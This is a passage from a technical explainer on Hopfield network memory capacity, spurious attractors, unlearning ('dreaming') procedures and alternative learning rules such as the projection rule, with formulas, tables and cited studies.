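Running the network warm and then cooling it avoids mixtures when there are few patterns, but it doesn't avoid the spin-glass states. With many patterns, according to the 1985 paper, spin-glass order sets in at a temperature of 1 + √α, where α is the load, while retrieval states never exist above a temperature of 1. At a load of 0.01, the spin-glass states appear at 1.1. A network that cools from a random state will therefore reach the spin-glass phase before any retrieval state exists. According to the paper's calculations, this phase is also stable against the growth of an overlap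 with any one pattern, so further cooling should not free the network. Cooling still helps if the network starts near a pattern, but only below the temperature at which that pattern's retrieval state appears.

Very close to zero temperature, even the intended retrieval states each divide into many states, which have the same overlap with the stored pattern and differ only in which neurons are wrong. The barriers between them are low, probably no higher than the square root of N. For recall, the whole cluster counts as one memory.

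### How many patterns fit

The load of 0.138 is one measure of how much a Hebbian network can store. Published capacities for a network of 10,000 neurons range from fewer than 300 to about 1,500 patterns, mostly because the criteria for successful storage differ.

The strictest requirement is that each pattern must be stable at every neuron. The flip probability at low load is close to √(α/2π) × e^(−1/(2α)), and multiplying it by N gives the expected number of wrong neurons in one pattern. If the load is 1/(2 ln N), where ln is the natural logarithm, the exponential equals 1/N and the expected number falls below one. For all P patterns to be free of errors, the expected number must also be multiplied by P, so the exponential has to shrink to about 1/N², which means a load of 1/(4 ln N). McEliece, Posner and colleagues proved in *The capacity of the Hopfield associative memory* (1987) that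 the limits for large networks are indeed N/(2 ln N) patterns if most of them must be exactly recoverable, and N/(4 ln N) if all of them must be. The corresponding loads both shrink towards zero as the network grows.

If the designer accepts a small percentage of errors, capacity grows in proportion to N. In 1982 Hopfield estimated it at 0.15N, using simulations and a noise argument like the one above, without the feedback. Stojnic gives Hopfield's estimate as about 0.14N with 0.4% errors. That error rate is close to the 0.36% in the table's first column, whereas the network settles at 1.6%. Hopfield's limit was nearly right, but his argument underestimated the errors there by a factor of four.

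The value of 0.138 comes from the replica method, which physicists developed for disordered magnets. The method averages over all possible sets of random patterns by studying several copies of a network that store the same set, then extrapolating to zero copies. Its simplest form assumes that every pair of copies is related in the same way. Amit and colleagues knew that this assumption fails at zero temperature, where it gives a negative entropy. Entropy at zero temperature is the logarithm of the number of lowest-energy states, and it cannot be negative because there is always at least one such state. The calculated entropy was only slightly negative for retrieval states at the limit (−0.0014 per neuron), but fifty times more negative for spin-glass states (−0.07). The theory's figures for recall are therefore more reliable than its figures for the spurious states.

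Relaxing the assumption changes the capacity only in the fourth decimal place. Steffan and Kühn (1994), in *Replica symmetry breaking in attractor neural network models*, found 0.137905 with the simple form, 0.138186 after one step of correction and 0.138187 after two. An earlier paper had reported 0.144 after the first step, which seemed to explain why simulations gave 0.145 ± 0.009. Steffan and Kühn could not reproduce this often quoted value. They concluded that it was wrong after checking their equations in several ways and having a colleague confirm their result with independent software. Stojnic's method, which does not use replicas, agrees with their first correction.

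Steffan and Kühn treated the gap between theory and simulation as an open question again. The gap is small for the standard network, where the theoretical capacity of 0.138 lies within the simulation's error margin. Their stronger evidence is a variant with only 10% of neurons active in each pattern, for which simulations gave a capacity of 0.585 ± 0.01 and the corrected theory gave 0.495. The short-lived states above the limit that the 1985 paper mentioned probably contribute to this gap, because they cannot be distinguished from true retrieval states in a zero-temperature simulation.

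Proven capacities are lower than the physicists' values. Stojnic lists lower bounds on capacity that rose from 0.056 to 0.071, 0.08 and finally 0.113. The first three require each pattern to lie inside a ring of states that all have higher energy than the pattern itself. The last uses a weaker criterion, which requires only a local minimum near the pattern. Under the ring criterion, Stojnic calculates a capacity of about 0.1295. Proving that recall must fail above some load is harder. In their 1993 review, *Rigorous Results on the Hopfield Model of Neural Networks*, Bovier and Gayrard noted that nobody had shown that the energy barriers disappear above a critical load, although numerical results implied it.

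For 10,000 neurons, the different criteria give:

| Criterion | Largest load | Patterns |
|---|---|---|
| Every pattern is free of errors | 1/(4 ln N) | 271 |
| Most patterns are free of errors | 1/(2 ln N) | 543 |
| A ring of higher energy surrounds each pattern | 0.1295 | 1,295 |
| A stable state lies close to each pattern (theory) | 0.138 | 1,380 |
| A stable state lies close to each pattern (simulation) | 0.145 ± 0.009 | 1,360 to 1,540 |
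| Hopfield's estimate | 0.15 | 1,500 |

Requiring perfect recall of every pattern limits such a network to a load of 0.027, where the patterns are the deepest minima. Allowing errors in 1.6% of neurons lets it store five times as many patterns, but the deepest minima are then all spurious.

All of these capacities assume that the patterns are random and independent, which is rarely true of real data. In *Capacity of the Hopfield-Hebbian dynamics with correlated patterns*, Stojnic (2026) calculates the capacity of a network that learns several noisy versions of each underlying pattern, and finds that this capacity depends on the number of versions and how closely they match the original. Capacity also differs for learning rules other than Hebb's.

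### How many unintended states there are

Spurious states are already exponentially numerous far below the memory's capacity, and at the capacity, 0.138, the intended states disappear. The number of spurious states may well also increase above the capacity. *Learning by Steering the Neural Dynamics* (2025) describes spurious minima and glassy states as proliferating there, and McAlister and colleagues cite earlier work that found an exponential increase. Such accounts give the impression that spurious states only become numerous once the memory overflows.

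*Convergence Results in an Associative Memory Model* (Komlos and Paturi, 1988) considers majority votes of all P stored patterns, with each pattern entering either as itself or reversed, which gives 2ᴾ combinations. The paper proves that, if the load is low enough, more than half of these combinations are almost stable, meaning that inputs hold all but a small fraction of the neurons firmly in place. A truly stable state then lies close to each almost stable combination.

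Several combinations might share the same stable state, so Komlos and Paturi select combinations far enough apart to rule this out. More than cᴾ combinations remain, for some constant c greater than 1. If P grows in proportion to N, the number of spurious states therefore grows exponentially with the size of the network, while there are only 2P intended states, including reverses.

They also remark that letting the patterns enter the vote with unequal weights strengthens the result. The guaranteed number of spurious states then grows exponentially with P² or N, whichever is smaller. Storing on the order of √N patterns (100 for 10,000 neurons) is therefore enough for the number of spurious states to grow exponentially with N, although the load of such a memory shrinks to zero as the network grows.

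In 1986 the physicist Elizabeth Gardner calculated an upper bound on the number of stable states at each distance from a stored pattern, measured as the fraction of neurons that differ. According to Komlos and Paturi, this bound also grows exponentially with N. Below a load of 0.113, her calculation shows a gap with no stable states between a group close to the pattern and a second group centred on a difference of one half, the distance between two unrelated states. Above 0.113 the bound no longer guarantees this gap, although recall continues up to 0.138.

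These results limit how many spurious states there can be and where they can lie, but don't list them. In 1993 Bovier and Gayrard noted that nobody had a full list of the local minima or a complete analysis of their depths. Gayrard has since described a family of mixtures in *Mixed memories in Hopfield networks*, but that family doesn't include the spin-glass states.

### How wide their basins are

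Komlos and Paturi show that some spurious states attract more than themselves and their immediate neighbours, so a large number of them can matter. They first proved that a large network of N neurons storing fewer than N/(4 ln N) patterns will correct any set of errors in up to 2.4% of its neurons. If all neurons update together, this takes a number of rounds proportional to ln(ln N), which is a handful for any practical network.

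They then proved a similar result for the exponentially many spurious states. If the network's starting state differs from a spurious state in no more than some fixed fraction of neurons, it will end very close to that state. Energy barriers surround these states as they surround the patterns. A designer watching the network settle would therefore see much the same behaviour whether it settled near a pattern or a spurious state. The proof doesn't show that the basins are equally wide. The fraction of errors that a spurious state can absorb differs from the 2.4% for patterns, and the paper doesn't calculate that fraction or the load below which the theorem applies.

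The 2.4% is a guarantee against the worst possible errors, and it greatly understates how well patterns attract typical cues. Komlos and Paturi cite a result by McEliece and colleagues that, below the same number of patterns, a large network will almost certainly correct random errors in a cue in a single round, as long as they affect a fixed fraction of neurons below one half.

The two figures differ so much because a few sets of errors point towards another attractor. For example, under the rule for three patterns, the network recalls pattern 1 only if its overlap with pattern 1 exceeds the sum of its overlaps with the other two. If one sixth of the neurons are changed, all in places where patterns 2 and 3 both disagree with pattern 1, the three overlaps become 2/3, 1/3 and 1/3. This is the borderline, and any further change of this kind sends the network into the mixture. The same number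 of random errors would leave the overlaps with patterns 2 and 3 near zero, and the network would recover easily. The guaranteed radius can therefore never exceed one sixth of the neurons, however few patterns the network stores.

At higher loads, the noise calculation roughly predicts the result of the first round of updates. At a load of 0.10, a cue with a random 20% of its values wrong has an overlap of 0.6 with its pattern. If all neurons update once, about 2.9% of them will be wrong. Later rounds correct less than the calculation predicts, because the remaining errors are concentrated where interference from the other patterns is strongest.

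In a very large network, a random starting state has an overlap of about 1/√N with each pattern. When the network runs, all these overlaps begin to grow together, and with many patterns no single one becomes much larger than the rest. Since the spin-glass states are stable against the growth of any one overlap, the 1985 theory implies that nearly all random starts should end in spurious states, even at loads where recall from a reasonable cue is almost perfect.

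In Hopfield's own experiment, most random starts ended on a stored pattern or its reverse even though the load of 0.167 was above the capacity, because the network was small. The interference at each neuron had a standard deviation of about 0.36, so each neuron had about a 0.36% chance of being unstable, and a pattern of 30 neurons had roughly a 10% chance of containing an unstable one. Most patterns were therefore stable, with no initial errors for the feedback to multiply. In a network of 10,000 neurons at the same load, about 70 neurons of each pattern would flip immediately.

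The small size also helped the random starts. The largest of a random state's five overlaps is often twice the typical 0.18, which gives one pattern a head start.

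## How does unlearning remove unintended states, and what are its limits?

Neither choosing dissimilar patterns nor cooling the network from a random state keeps a well-filled memory free of spurious states, and both approaches leave the connections as the Hebb rule set them. In the 1983 paper that contains the example of Walter and Harold, Hopfield and colleagues changed the connections instead, by a procedure they called unlearning. (Researchers now also use the word for deleting the influence of particular training data from a model, which is a different problem.)

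### The 1983 procedure

Hopfield and colleagues were first trying to solve another problem. Random starting states lead to some memories far more often than to others, which they described informally as the "50% of all stimuli remind me of sex" problem. Their remedy was to weaken whatever state the network reached:

1. Set the connections with the Hebb rule.
2. Give every neuron a random value.
3. Let the network update until it settles in some state S*.
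4. Change each connection wᵢⱼ to wᵢⱼ − (ε/N) × Sᵢ*Sⱼ*, where ε is a small positive number.
5. Go back to step 2 and repeat.

Step 4 is the Hebb rule with its sign reversed and its strength multiplied by ε. Each connection changes according to the values of its own two neurons, as in Hebbian learning. The steps after step 1 don't use the list of patterns. Francis Crick and Graeme Mitchison proposed in the same year that dream sleep does something similar in the brain, so later papers often call each round a "dream".

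Hopfield and colleagues tested the procedure on 32 neurons with five stored memories and ε = 0.01. Before unlearning, the most accessible memory attracted about three times as many random starts as the least accessible one. After about 200 rounds, the ratio was 1.4, and the total accessibility of the spurious states had also dropped. The published curves are noisy and come from one small network, so they show that the effect occurs but not how large it usually is.

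The paper also tested two simpler changes, clipping the connections and adding a threshold effect, but neither improved recall as much as unlearning did. The paper presumed this was because neither change uses information about how accessible each state is. It also warned that too much unlearning eventually destroys the stored memories.

### Why the procedure needs no list of spurious states

Unlearning a state raises its energy by ε/2 per neuron. It raises the energy of every other state by ε/2 per neuron times the square of that state's overlap with the unlearned one. The energy of a state with an overlap of 1/2 therefore rises a quarter as much, and the energy of an unrelated state hardly changes.

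The 1983 paper explains why unlearning makes access to memories more even. Deep energy valleys tend to be wide, so random starts end in them most often, and the procedure raises them most often. As a valley rises it narrows, and more of the random starts end elsewhere.

This doesn't explain why unlearning weakens spurious states more than memories. In Hopfield's 1982 experiment, about 90% of random starts ended at or near a stored pattern or its reverse, so in such a network most rounds of unlearning would weaken an intended state. The 1983 paper says that only a detailed analysis shows why spurious states are so sensitive, but doesn't include one.

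In a large network that stores three random patterns, about 65% of random starts lead to a pattern or its reverse, and the other 35% lead to mixtures. If unlearning weakened only the patterns, and all three equally, every connection would shrink in the same proportion. The network's behavior would not change, because a neuron responds only to the sign of its input.

Unlearning the mixtures of three patterns slightly weakens both the patterns and the mixtures, and adds a penalty that applies only to the mixtures. There are four mixtures if we count a mixture and its reverse as one. At each neuron, a mixture takes the majority vote of the three patterns' values, some possibly reversed, and the majority vote of three values equals half their sum minus half their product. When we add up the four mixtures' Hebb terms, the cross terms cancel, leaving one Hebb term for each pattern and one for a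 fourth state, whose value at each neuron is the product of the three patterns' values there. Unlearning subtracts all four of these terms. Subtracting the last one penalizes only the mixtures, because each mixture has an overlap of 1/2 with the product state or its reverse, while the patterns have no overlap with it.

Let a be the total amount of unlearning that each pattern has received (ε times the number of visits), and b the amount that each mixture has received. The inputs that hold a pattern in place now have size

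1 − a − b

and the weakest inputs that hold a mixture in place have size

½ × (1 − a − 2b)

The second expression reaches zero while the first still equals b, so the mixtures always disappear before the patterns. At the starting accessibilities and with ε = 0.01, this would take about 255 rounds and leave the patterns and their reverses as the only attractors. Every later round would weaken a pattern, and after about 320 rounds the patterns' share of the connections would be gone. These numbers are approximate because the basins change size during unlearning, but the order in which the states disappear doesn't depend on these changes.

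The same reasoning gives a rough limit on unlearning for any number of patterns. The Hebb rule adds each of the P patterns with strength 1, and each round of unlearning removes strength ε, so about P/ε rounds remove as much as the rule added. For the 1983 experiment the limit is 500 rounds, and the published run stopped at less than half of that.

ε must be small because a single round at ε = 1 would remove a pattern completely. Camilli and Mézard (2023) do this deliberately in *The Decimation Scheme for Symmetric Matrix Factorization* to recover the patterns from a noisy copy of the connections. Whenever the network yields an estimate of one pattern, they record it and subtract its whole Hebb term, which reduces interference with the remaining patterns. Any errors in the estimate remain in the connections as additional noise. A memory that has to keep working must keep its patterns, so unlearning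 takes many small steps and relies on the differences that build up over those steps.

### The largest eigenvalues

A memory that stores more patterns has too many spurious states to analyze one at a time, so we use the eigenvectors of its connection matrix instead. An eigenvector is a list of N numbers that the matrix only multiplies by a factor, called its eigenvalue. The energy of any state is −½ times the sum of the eigenvalues, each weighted by the square of the state's component along that eigenvector. Low-energy states therefore tend to have large components along the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues.

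The Hebb rule with P random patterns gives two groups of eigenvectors. N − P of them are orthogonal to every pattern and have eigenvalue −α, where α is the load. The other P are combinations of the patterns, with eigenvalues between 1 − 2√α and 1 + 2√α, or 0.37 to 1.63 at a load of 0.10. If the patterns were exactly orthogonal, these P eigenvalues would all be equal, so their spread is another measure of how much the patterns interfere. A stored pattern overlaps with combinations from the whole range, while a spin-glass state gets its lower energy by overlapping more with those that have the largest eigenvalues.

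A network that settles from a random start usually ends in a state that leans toward the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues, so subtracting that state's Hebb term lowers those eigenvalues most. In *Eigenvector dreaming*, Benedetti, Carillo and colleagues (2023) tracked the eigenvalues during unlearning. The largest fell, and all the others rose by the same small amount in each round, because the eigenvalues of a network without self-connections add up to zero. The top of the range gradually flattened into a plateau. In a network of 100 neurons, most eigenvectors barely changed. The exceptions were at the two ends of the range, where the eigenvalues had become almost equal and individual eigenvectors were no longer well defined.

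The plateau improves recall because every pattern is a combination of only the P blends. If all the blends have the same positive eigenvalue, the connections return each pattern multiplied by that number, so every neuron receives an input with the correct sign and the other patterns cause no interference. The projection rule, which the next section covers, produces connections with this property in one calculation.

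This also explains how unlearning can restore recall in a network that has lost it. At loads above 0.138, every attractor of a large Hebbian network is spurious, so unlearning visits no stored patterns at first. But the connections still contain blends of the stored patterns, and unlearning only has to make their eigenvalues more equal.

To test this account, the 2023 paper removed the random starts and the settling. Each round of its procedure finds the eigenvector whose eigenvalue is largest in size and subtracts ε times its Hebb term. This works up to a load of about 0.55, compared with about 0.59 for ordinary unlearning. A simpler version, which calculates the eigenvectors only once, at the beginning, reaches about 0.57. At a load of 0.4, all three methods recovered patterns from damaged cues equally well. Most of the benefit of unlearning therefore seems to come from levelling the eigenvalues,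 and the random starts are one way of finding which ones to lower.

### When to stop

*"Unlearning" increases the storage capacity of content addressable memories* (Kleinfeld and Pendergraft, 1987) showed in simulations that unlearning substantially increases how much a network can store. In the early 1990s, Leo van Hemmen and colleagues established that the gain depends on stopping at the right time. *Daydreaming Hopfield Networks and their surprising effectiveness on correlated data* (Serricchio, Bocchi and colleagues, 2024), which cites that work, reports that too much unlearning can leave the network unable to retrieve any memory unless the number of rounds is tuned.

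Benedetti, Ventura and colleagues (2022), in *Supervised perceptron learning vs unsupervised Hebbian unlearning*, measured how long a network can hold every stored pattern without error during unlearning. They tracked the stability of each neuron in each pattern, which is the neuron's input multiplied by its correct value and divided by the overall size of its connections. The network holds every pattern without error if the smallest stability is above zero. During unlearning, this minimum starts below zero, rises above it, peaks and then falls back below zero.

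From simulations with 300 to 800 neurons, the 2022 paper fitted formulas for the three turning points. All three are proportional to N/ε, so halving ε doubles the number of rounds. For 1,000 neurons and ε = 0.01, the formulas give approximately:

| Load | Patterns | All patterns stable from round | Minimum stability peaks at | All patterns stable until |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 300 | 15,000 | 26,000 | 34,000 |
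| 0.4 | 400 | 27,000 | 36,000 | 42,000 |
| 0.5 | 500 | 40,000 | 46,000 | 50,000 |

The peak comes a little before the rough limit of P/ε, which is 30,000, 40,000 and 50,000 rounds for these three loads. The designer can stop anywhere within a range of rounds. At a load of 0.3, the last round in the range is more than twice the first, but at 0.5 it is only a quarter later. The range shrinks to nothing at a load of 0.589 ± 0.003, which is the procedure's capacity. This is more than four times the Hebb rule's 0.138, and recall is free of errors. Benedetti and colleagues note that both the capacity and the dependence on N/ε agree with earlier studies.

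The best time to stop unlearning is before minimum stability peaks. At a load of 0.4, patterns had the widest basins of attraction at the first of the three turning points, when the least stable neuron was only just stable. Another 9,000 rounds at the settings in the table would make that neuron more stable but shrink the basins, so a designer who judged progress by minimum stability alone would continue unlearning for too long.

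Finding the point at which to stop unlearning requires information that the procedure itself doesn't use. The designer has to check the stored patterns during unlearning, or know the load and trust a formula that Benedetti and colleagues fitted to random patterns. Each round follows the same steps before and after the stopping point. The network starts in a random state, settles, and weakens the state it reaches. Nothing in the later rounds shows that the weakened states are now mostly intended ones.

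The eigenvector procedures fail differently when they run too long. In the version with fixed eigenvectors, the smallest stability plateaus for a while. At loads below 0.5, all the connections then shrink to zero after P/ε rounds. In simulations, where ε is not infinitely small, the eigenvalues instead cycle and the stability oscillates. At loads above 0.5, the procedure gets stuck on a single eigenvector that has no overlap with any pattern. Subtracting it makes its negative eigenvalue more negative, so the procedure selects it again, and it eventually dominates the connections.

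### Comparison with training on the patterns

The 2022 paper mainly compares unlearning with a supervised method, the symmetric perceptron. This algorithm checks the stability of every neuron in every stored pattern. Where the stability is below a chosen margin k, it strengthens the connections that support the neuron's correct value, and it stops when all the stabilities exceed k. Larger margins give wider basins, up to a maximum margin that only one set of connections satisfies. The algorithm needs the complete list of patterns at every step.

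At loads of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, unlearning that stopped at its best point gave basins as wide as those of the perceptron near its maximum margin, within the precision of the simulations. This held when Benedetti and colleagues extrapolated their results to an infinitely large network. The two methods also produced very similar connections, even at higher loads, where both ended further from the original Hebbian connections.

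The equivalence between unlearning and the perceptron is surprising because the perceptron uses the stored patterns throughout training, while unlearning uses only the states that the network falls into. In the eigenvalue account, the connections already contain blends of the patterns, so unlearning has some of the information that the perceptron gets from the list of patterns, in another form. The equivalence holds only if unlearning is stopped at the right point, whereas the perceptron finds that point by itself. It also holds only up to a load of 0.589, while the theoretical maximum for symmetric connections and random patterns is 1.

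### The negative phase of a Boltzmann machine

A Boltzmann machine is a network like Hopfield's that runs at a temperature above zero and learns its connections from examples. The aim of training is for the network, when left to run, to visit states about as often as they occur in the data. At temperature T, the network visits a state S with probability

e^(−E(S)/T)/Z

where Z is the sum of e^(−E/T) over all possible states, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. The training rule increases the probability of the examples. Lowering their energy helps, but if the energies of other states fall as well, Z grows and cancels some of the gain. Taking both effects into account gives the rule

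change in wᵢⱼ ∝ (average of SᵢSⱼ over the examples) − (average of SᵢSⱼ over the network's own states)

The first average is the Hebb rule. The second, which researchers call the negative phase, is unlearning. The network runs freely, and the rule subtracts the Hebb terms of the states the network visits. This is needed because the network can give most of its probability to the examples only if training lowers the probability of all the other states it tends to visit, whether or not they are spurious.

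The 1983 procedure differs from this rule in three ways. It runs at zero temperature. It starts from random states, so a state's share of the unlearning depends on the width of its basin, whereas in a Boltzmann machine it depends on the state's energy. Most importantly, the Hebb rule supplies the whole positive phase once, at the beginning, and only the negative phase continues. In Boltzmann training the two phases run together and cancel once the network's own states have the same statistics as the examples, so the connections stop changing on average. In the 1983 procedure nothing offsets the subtraction, so the experimenter must decide when to stop.

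According to a Sapienza Università di Roma page on his research, physicist Enrico Ventura's thesis derives the unlearning rule from a regularized version of Boltzmann machine training, which adds a penalty to constrain the solution. In the thesis, unlearning performs about as well as the traditional training.

### Daydreaming

Serricchio and colleagues restored the missing half of the rule and called the result Daydreaming, because it no longer separates a "day" that stores patterns from a "night" that erases spurious states. In each round, the algorithm picks one stored pattern ξ at random, lets the network settle from a random start into a state S*, and changes each connection by

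(1/(τN)) × (ξᵢξⱼ − Sᵢ*Sⱼ*)

where τ sets the pace, with larger values meaning smaller steps. After every N rounds, which make up an epoch, the algorithm rescales all the connections to keep them within bounds.

If the random start leads to the pattern the algorithm just picked, the two terms cancel and the weights stay the same. If random starts lead to all the patterns equally often and to nothing else, the changes cancel on average. A spurious state's energy rises each time the network reaches it, and no matching term lowers it again.

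In the simulations, the network's performance levelled off after about τ epochs and did not deteriorate afterwards. The value of τ hardly mattered above a few dozen. The final connections did not depend on whether training started from the Hebb rule, zero or random values. Individual connections kept fluctuating because every round involves random choices, but their effect on recall stayed the same.

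With 1,000 neurons and a load of 0.4, Daydreaming recovered patterns almost perfectly from cues with an overlap of about 0.7 or more, meaning up to about 15% of their values were wrong. This matches the best results of unlearning in the 2022 study, and Daydreaming does not require a search for the stopping point. It also keeps random patterns stable up to a load of 1, beyond the limit of 0.589. However, the basins narrow as the load increases and vanish at 1, where the network can recognise a pattern but not correct errors.

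Daydreaming's drawback is that, unlike the 1983 procedure, it needs the patterns throughout training, so the designer must keep a complete copy of everything the network is meant to store. Only the search for states to weaken works without that copy.

Serricchio and colleagues also tested patterns that resemble one another, which earlier unlearning methods handled poorly. They drew a set of random features, each a list of +1s and −1s, and made each pattern by adding up the features with random weights and keeping only the sign of each sum. Daydreaming gave these correlated patterns wider basins than it gave random patterns. At a load of 1, where the basins of random patterns have vanished, the correlated patterns still had large basins.

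In one of these tests, the features became attractors with wide basins, although the algorithm had never received them. The test used 1,000 neurons, 500 patterns and 100 features, so a feature's overlap with any one pattern is typically only about 0.08. These attractors are spurious by the definition used so far, so the algorithm created spurious states as well as removing them. But the new attractors represent structure that the listed patterns share.

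Serricchio and colleagues found a similar effect with MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, using images cropped to 196 black or white pixels. The network stored somewhere between 80 and 160 images perfectly. When they trained it on more than 10,000, it could no longer store individual images. Its attractors had an overlap of about 0.75 with both training images and new ones, and about 0.85 with the average image of a digit.

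This training needed a cap on the strength of each connection. Pixels at the edge of the images almost always have the same value, so without the cap the algorithm kept strengthening the connections between them. When it rescaled the connections, all the others shrank towards zero.

Spurious states rarely remained in a further experiment at a low load. The researchers stored only the ten average digits and started the network from test images it had not seen. About 67.5% of the images ended at the correct digit. Depending on the digit, between 0.3% and 3.0% ended in a spurious state, and the rest ended at the wrong digit. Most of the errors in this test therefore came from the boundaries between intended attractors, and removing every spurious state would have raised accuracy by at most about three percentage points.

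### A calculation for large networks

The capacity of 0.589 comes from simulations. A direct theory of the 1983 procedure is difficult because each round depends on where the network settled in all the earlier ones. Takeuchi, Takahashi and Kabashima (2026), in *Analysis of the Hopfield Model Incorporating the Effects of Unlearning*, instead analysed a related method that Kazuo Nokura proposed in 1996. It removes unwanted correlations in a single step:

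new wᵢⱼ = wᵢⱼ − ε × (average of SᵢSⱼ at a high temperature)

The average is the negative phase of a Boltzmann machine, taken at a temperature too high for the network to stay near any pattern. Takeuchi and colleagues write this temperature as 1/γ, so a small γ means a high temperature. The hope is that correlations at this temperature contain a lot of information about spurious states and are little affected by the retrieval states.

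In Nokura's estimate, which the 2026 paper reviews, the subtraction helps because it reduces the interference more than it reduces the signal that holds a pattern in place. At ε = 0.5 and γ = 0.4, the signal falls from 1 to about 0.67. At a load of 0.138, the interference falls from 0.37 under the Hebb rule to about 0.17, so the ratio of signal to interference rises from 2.7 to about 3.8.

The eigenvalues change much as they do in the repeated procedure. An eigenvalue λ becomes

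λ − ε/(1 − γλ)

and the amount subtracted grows with λ. At a load of 0.10, eigenvalues between 1 and 1.63 were originally between 1.10 and 1.73 above those of the pattern-free eigenvectors. After the subtraction, they all lie between about 0.75 and 0.85 above them, so the top of the range is much flatter. Takeuchi and colleagues caution that this formula alone does not determine the capacity, because the pattern that the network is recalling needs separate treatment.

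For the same values of ε and γ, the replica method, in the simple form that Amit and colleagues applied to the original network, gives a capacity of about 0.272, roughly twice the Hebbian value. The spin-glass region also shrinks considerably, which supports the claim that unlearning suppresses spurious states. The capacity depends strongly on ε and γ. It reaches about 0.4 in a narrow crescent of parameter values, and much of the benefit disappears outside it. The method therefore still needs tuning, but of the strength and temperature of one subtraction instead of the number of rounds.

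These figures are approximate. The calculation replaces the true correlations with a formula that is accurate only at high temperatures, and γ = 0.4 is not very small. The simple replica method also becomes unreliable close to zero temperature, so the exact capacity could differ from the calculated value, as it did slightly for the original network.

The simulations that accompany the theory used up to 5,000 neurons, updated them all at once, and always started exactly on a stored pattern. They therefore test whether patterns remain stable, but not how well the network corrects a damaged cue. Their results agree reasonably well with the theory where recall is good. The method is also a substitute for the 1983 procedure, which has a higher measured capacity than any value in the calculation.

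Unlearning also has a side effect in the theory. In the original network, retrieval states can persist as metastable states at loads and temperatures where they no longer have the lowest energy. After unlearning, this metastable region disappears above a certain temperature. Takeuchi and colleagues can't yet explain this in detail, but they suggest that the subtraction weakens unwanted metastable states and may also weaken metastable retrieval states.

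## Can a better learning rule or network design leave only the intended states?

Unlearning improves the Hebb connections over thousands of small steps. A designer who still has the patterns can calculate better connections from them directly, or can change the neurons or the energy function. Most papers judge these methods by capacity, the number of patterns that stay retrievable. But high capacity doesn't rule out spurious attractors, because a network can store every pattern perfectly and still have them.

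### The projection rule

Patterns interfere under the Hebb rule because they overlap. The projection rule, also known as the pseudo-inverse rule, corrects for these overlaps exactly. Personnaz and colleagues proposed it for associative memories in 1985. Let C(a,b) be the overlap between patterns a and b, and let K be the inverse of the table C. This means that the sum of K(a,b) × C(b,c) over all patterns b is 1 if a and c are the same pattern and 0 if they differ. The connections are then

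wᵢⱼ = (1/N) × Σ ξᵢᵃ K(a,b) ξⱼᵇ

where the sum runs over every pair of patterns a and b, including a = b.

Suppose the network is exactly in pattern c. The input to neuron i is the sum of wᵢⱼξⱼᶜ over all neurons j. Summing over j turns each ξⱼᵇ in the formula into the overlap C(b,c), and the inverse table cancels every term except the one for pattern c, so the input is exactly ξᵢᶜ. For example, suppose the network stores two patterns with an overlap of 0.5 and is in pattern 1. The Hebb rule gives inputs of size 1.5 to neurons where the patterns agree and 0.5 where they differ, while the projection rule gives every neuron an input of size 1.

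The table C has an inverse only if the patterns are linearly independent, meaning that no pattern is a weighted sum of the others. A network of N neurons can therefore store at most N patterns this way, a load of 1. The rule is also less convenient than Hebb's, because each connection depends on the overlaps between whole patterns, and adding one pattern generally changes the terms for all the others.

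Kanter and Sompolinsky (1987) studied a version of this network in which the energy of a state is its squared distance from the set of all weighted sums of the patterns. The stored patterns belong to that set, so their energy is zero and they are global minima at every load below 1. Under the Hebb rule, by contrast, spin-glass states have lower energy than the patterns above a load of about 0.05.

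Other attractors remain. For a fixed number of random patterns and unlimited neurons, Kanter and Sompolinsky found that the spurious states are identical to the mixtures in Hopfield's network. Random patterns in a large network have overlaps close to 0, so C and K both have 1s on the diagonal and values near 0 elsewhere, and the projection rule becomes the Hebb rule. If the patterns are exactly orthogonal, the two rules give the same connections. The ten orthogonal patterns in 1,024 neurons from the earlier example therefore still produce all 29,504 mixtures under the projection rule.

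With many patterns, spin-glass states also persist as metastable states. The simple replica method predicts that their energy equals that of the patterns at a load of 1 − 2/π, or about 0.36, and that they disappear above that load. Simulations of up to 400 neurons showed no such change in the spurious states, so the prediction may come from the method's approximations. The simulations also showed that the patterns' basins shrink steadily with load and vanish at a load of 1. This is partly because self-connections supply, on average, a fraction α of the input that holds a pattern in place, where α is the load. Without them, only about 1 − α of that input remains.

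### Dreaming in a single formula

Fachechi, Agliari and Barra (2018) connected the Hebb rule to the projection rule through a form of unlearning in *Dreaming neural networks*. An earlier procedure by Plakhov and Semenov puts the network in a random state, calculates every neuron's input h without letting the network settle, and subtracts ε × hᵢhⱼ from each connection. On average, each step lowers an eigenvalue λ of the connection matrix by ελ². Large eigenvalues fall fastest, and after a total amount t of unlearning, λ becomes λ/(1 + tλ).

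These eigenvalues all shrink towards zero as t grows, so Fachechi and colleagues multiplied the connections by 1 + t. An eigenvalue λ of the Hebbian matrix then becomes

λ(1 + t)/(1 + tλ)

At t = 0 this is the Hebb rule. As t grows without limit, every positive eigenvalue approaches 1 and the connections approach those of the projection rule. The designer can therefore choose any point between the two rules without running a single dream:

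| Amount of dreaming, t | Positive eigenvalues at load 0.10 | Capacity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (Hebb rule) | 0.47 to 1.73 | 0.138 |
| 1 | 0.64 to 1.27 | about 0.4 |
| 5 | 0.84 to 1.08 | about 0.8 |
| unlimited (projection rule) | 1 | 1 |

These eigenvalues include the self-connections, which add 0.10 to each. For the last row, the replica calculation gives 1.07, which is impossible for symmetric connections. Fachechi and colleagues attribute the excess to the simple form of the replica method.

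They describe the factor 1 + t as reinforcing the memories and the rest of the formula as removing mixtures, and conclude that removal needs reinforcement to work well. That is true only at temperatures above zero. Without the factor, the highest temperature at which a lightly loaded network can recall anything falls to 1/(1 + t), or 0.17 at t = 5. At zero temperature the factor has no effect, because multiplying all the connections by the same positive number doesn't change the network's behavior.

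The formula doesn't remove mixtures from a lightly loaded network either. If the patterns are orthogonal, every positive eigenvalue is 1 and stays at 1 however large t is. A large network that stores three random patterns is very close to this case, so about 35% of its random starts still end in mixtures, however long it dreams. The 1983 procedure removes such mixtures because the network settles into them. A rule that depends only on the overlaps between patterns can't single them out. At higher loads, a spin-glass phase also survives. Even at t = 1,000, the network has the same kinds of phase as Hopfield's, although the region where recall works is much larger.

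### Two patterns per neuron

The limit of 1 applies to symmetric connections. If the connection from neuron i to neuron j can differ from the connection back, each neuron's incoming connections can be chosen separately, and storage becomes N independent problems, one per neuron. Neuron i has to give the right value, +1 or −1, for each of the P patterns. Its connections define a plane through the origin, which must separate the patterns that need a +1 from those that need a −1.

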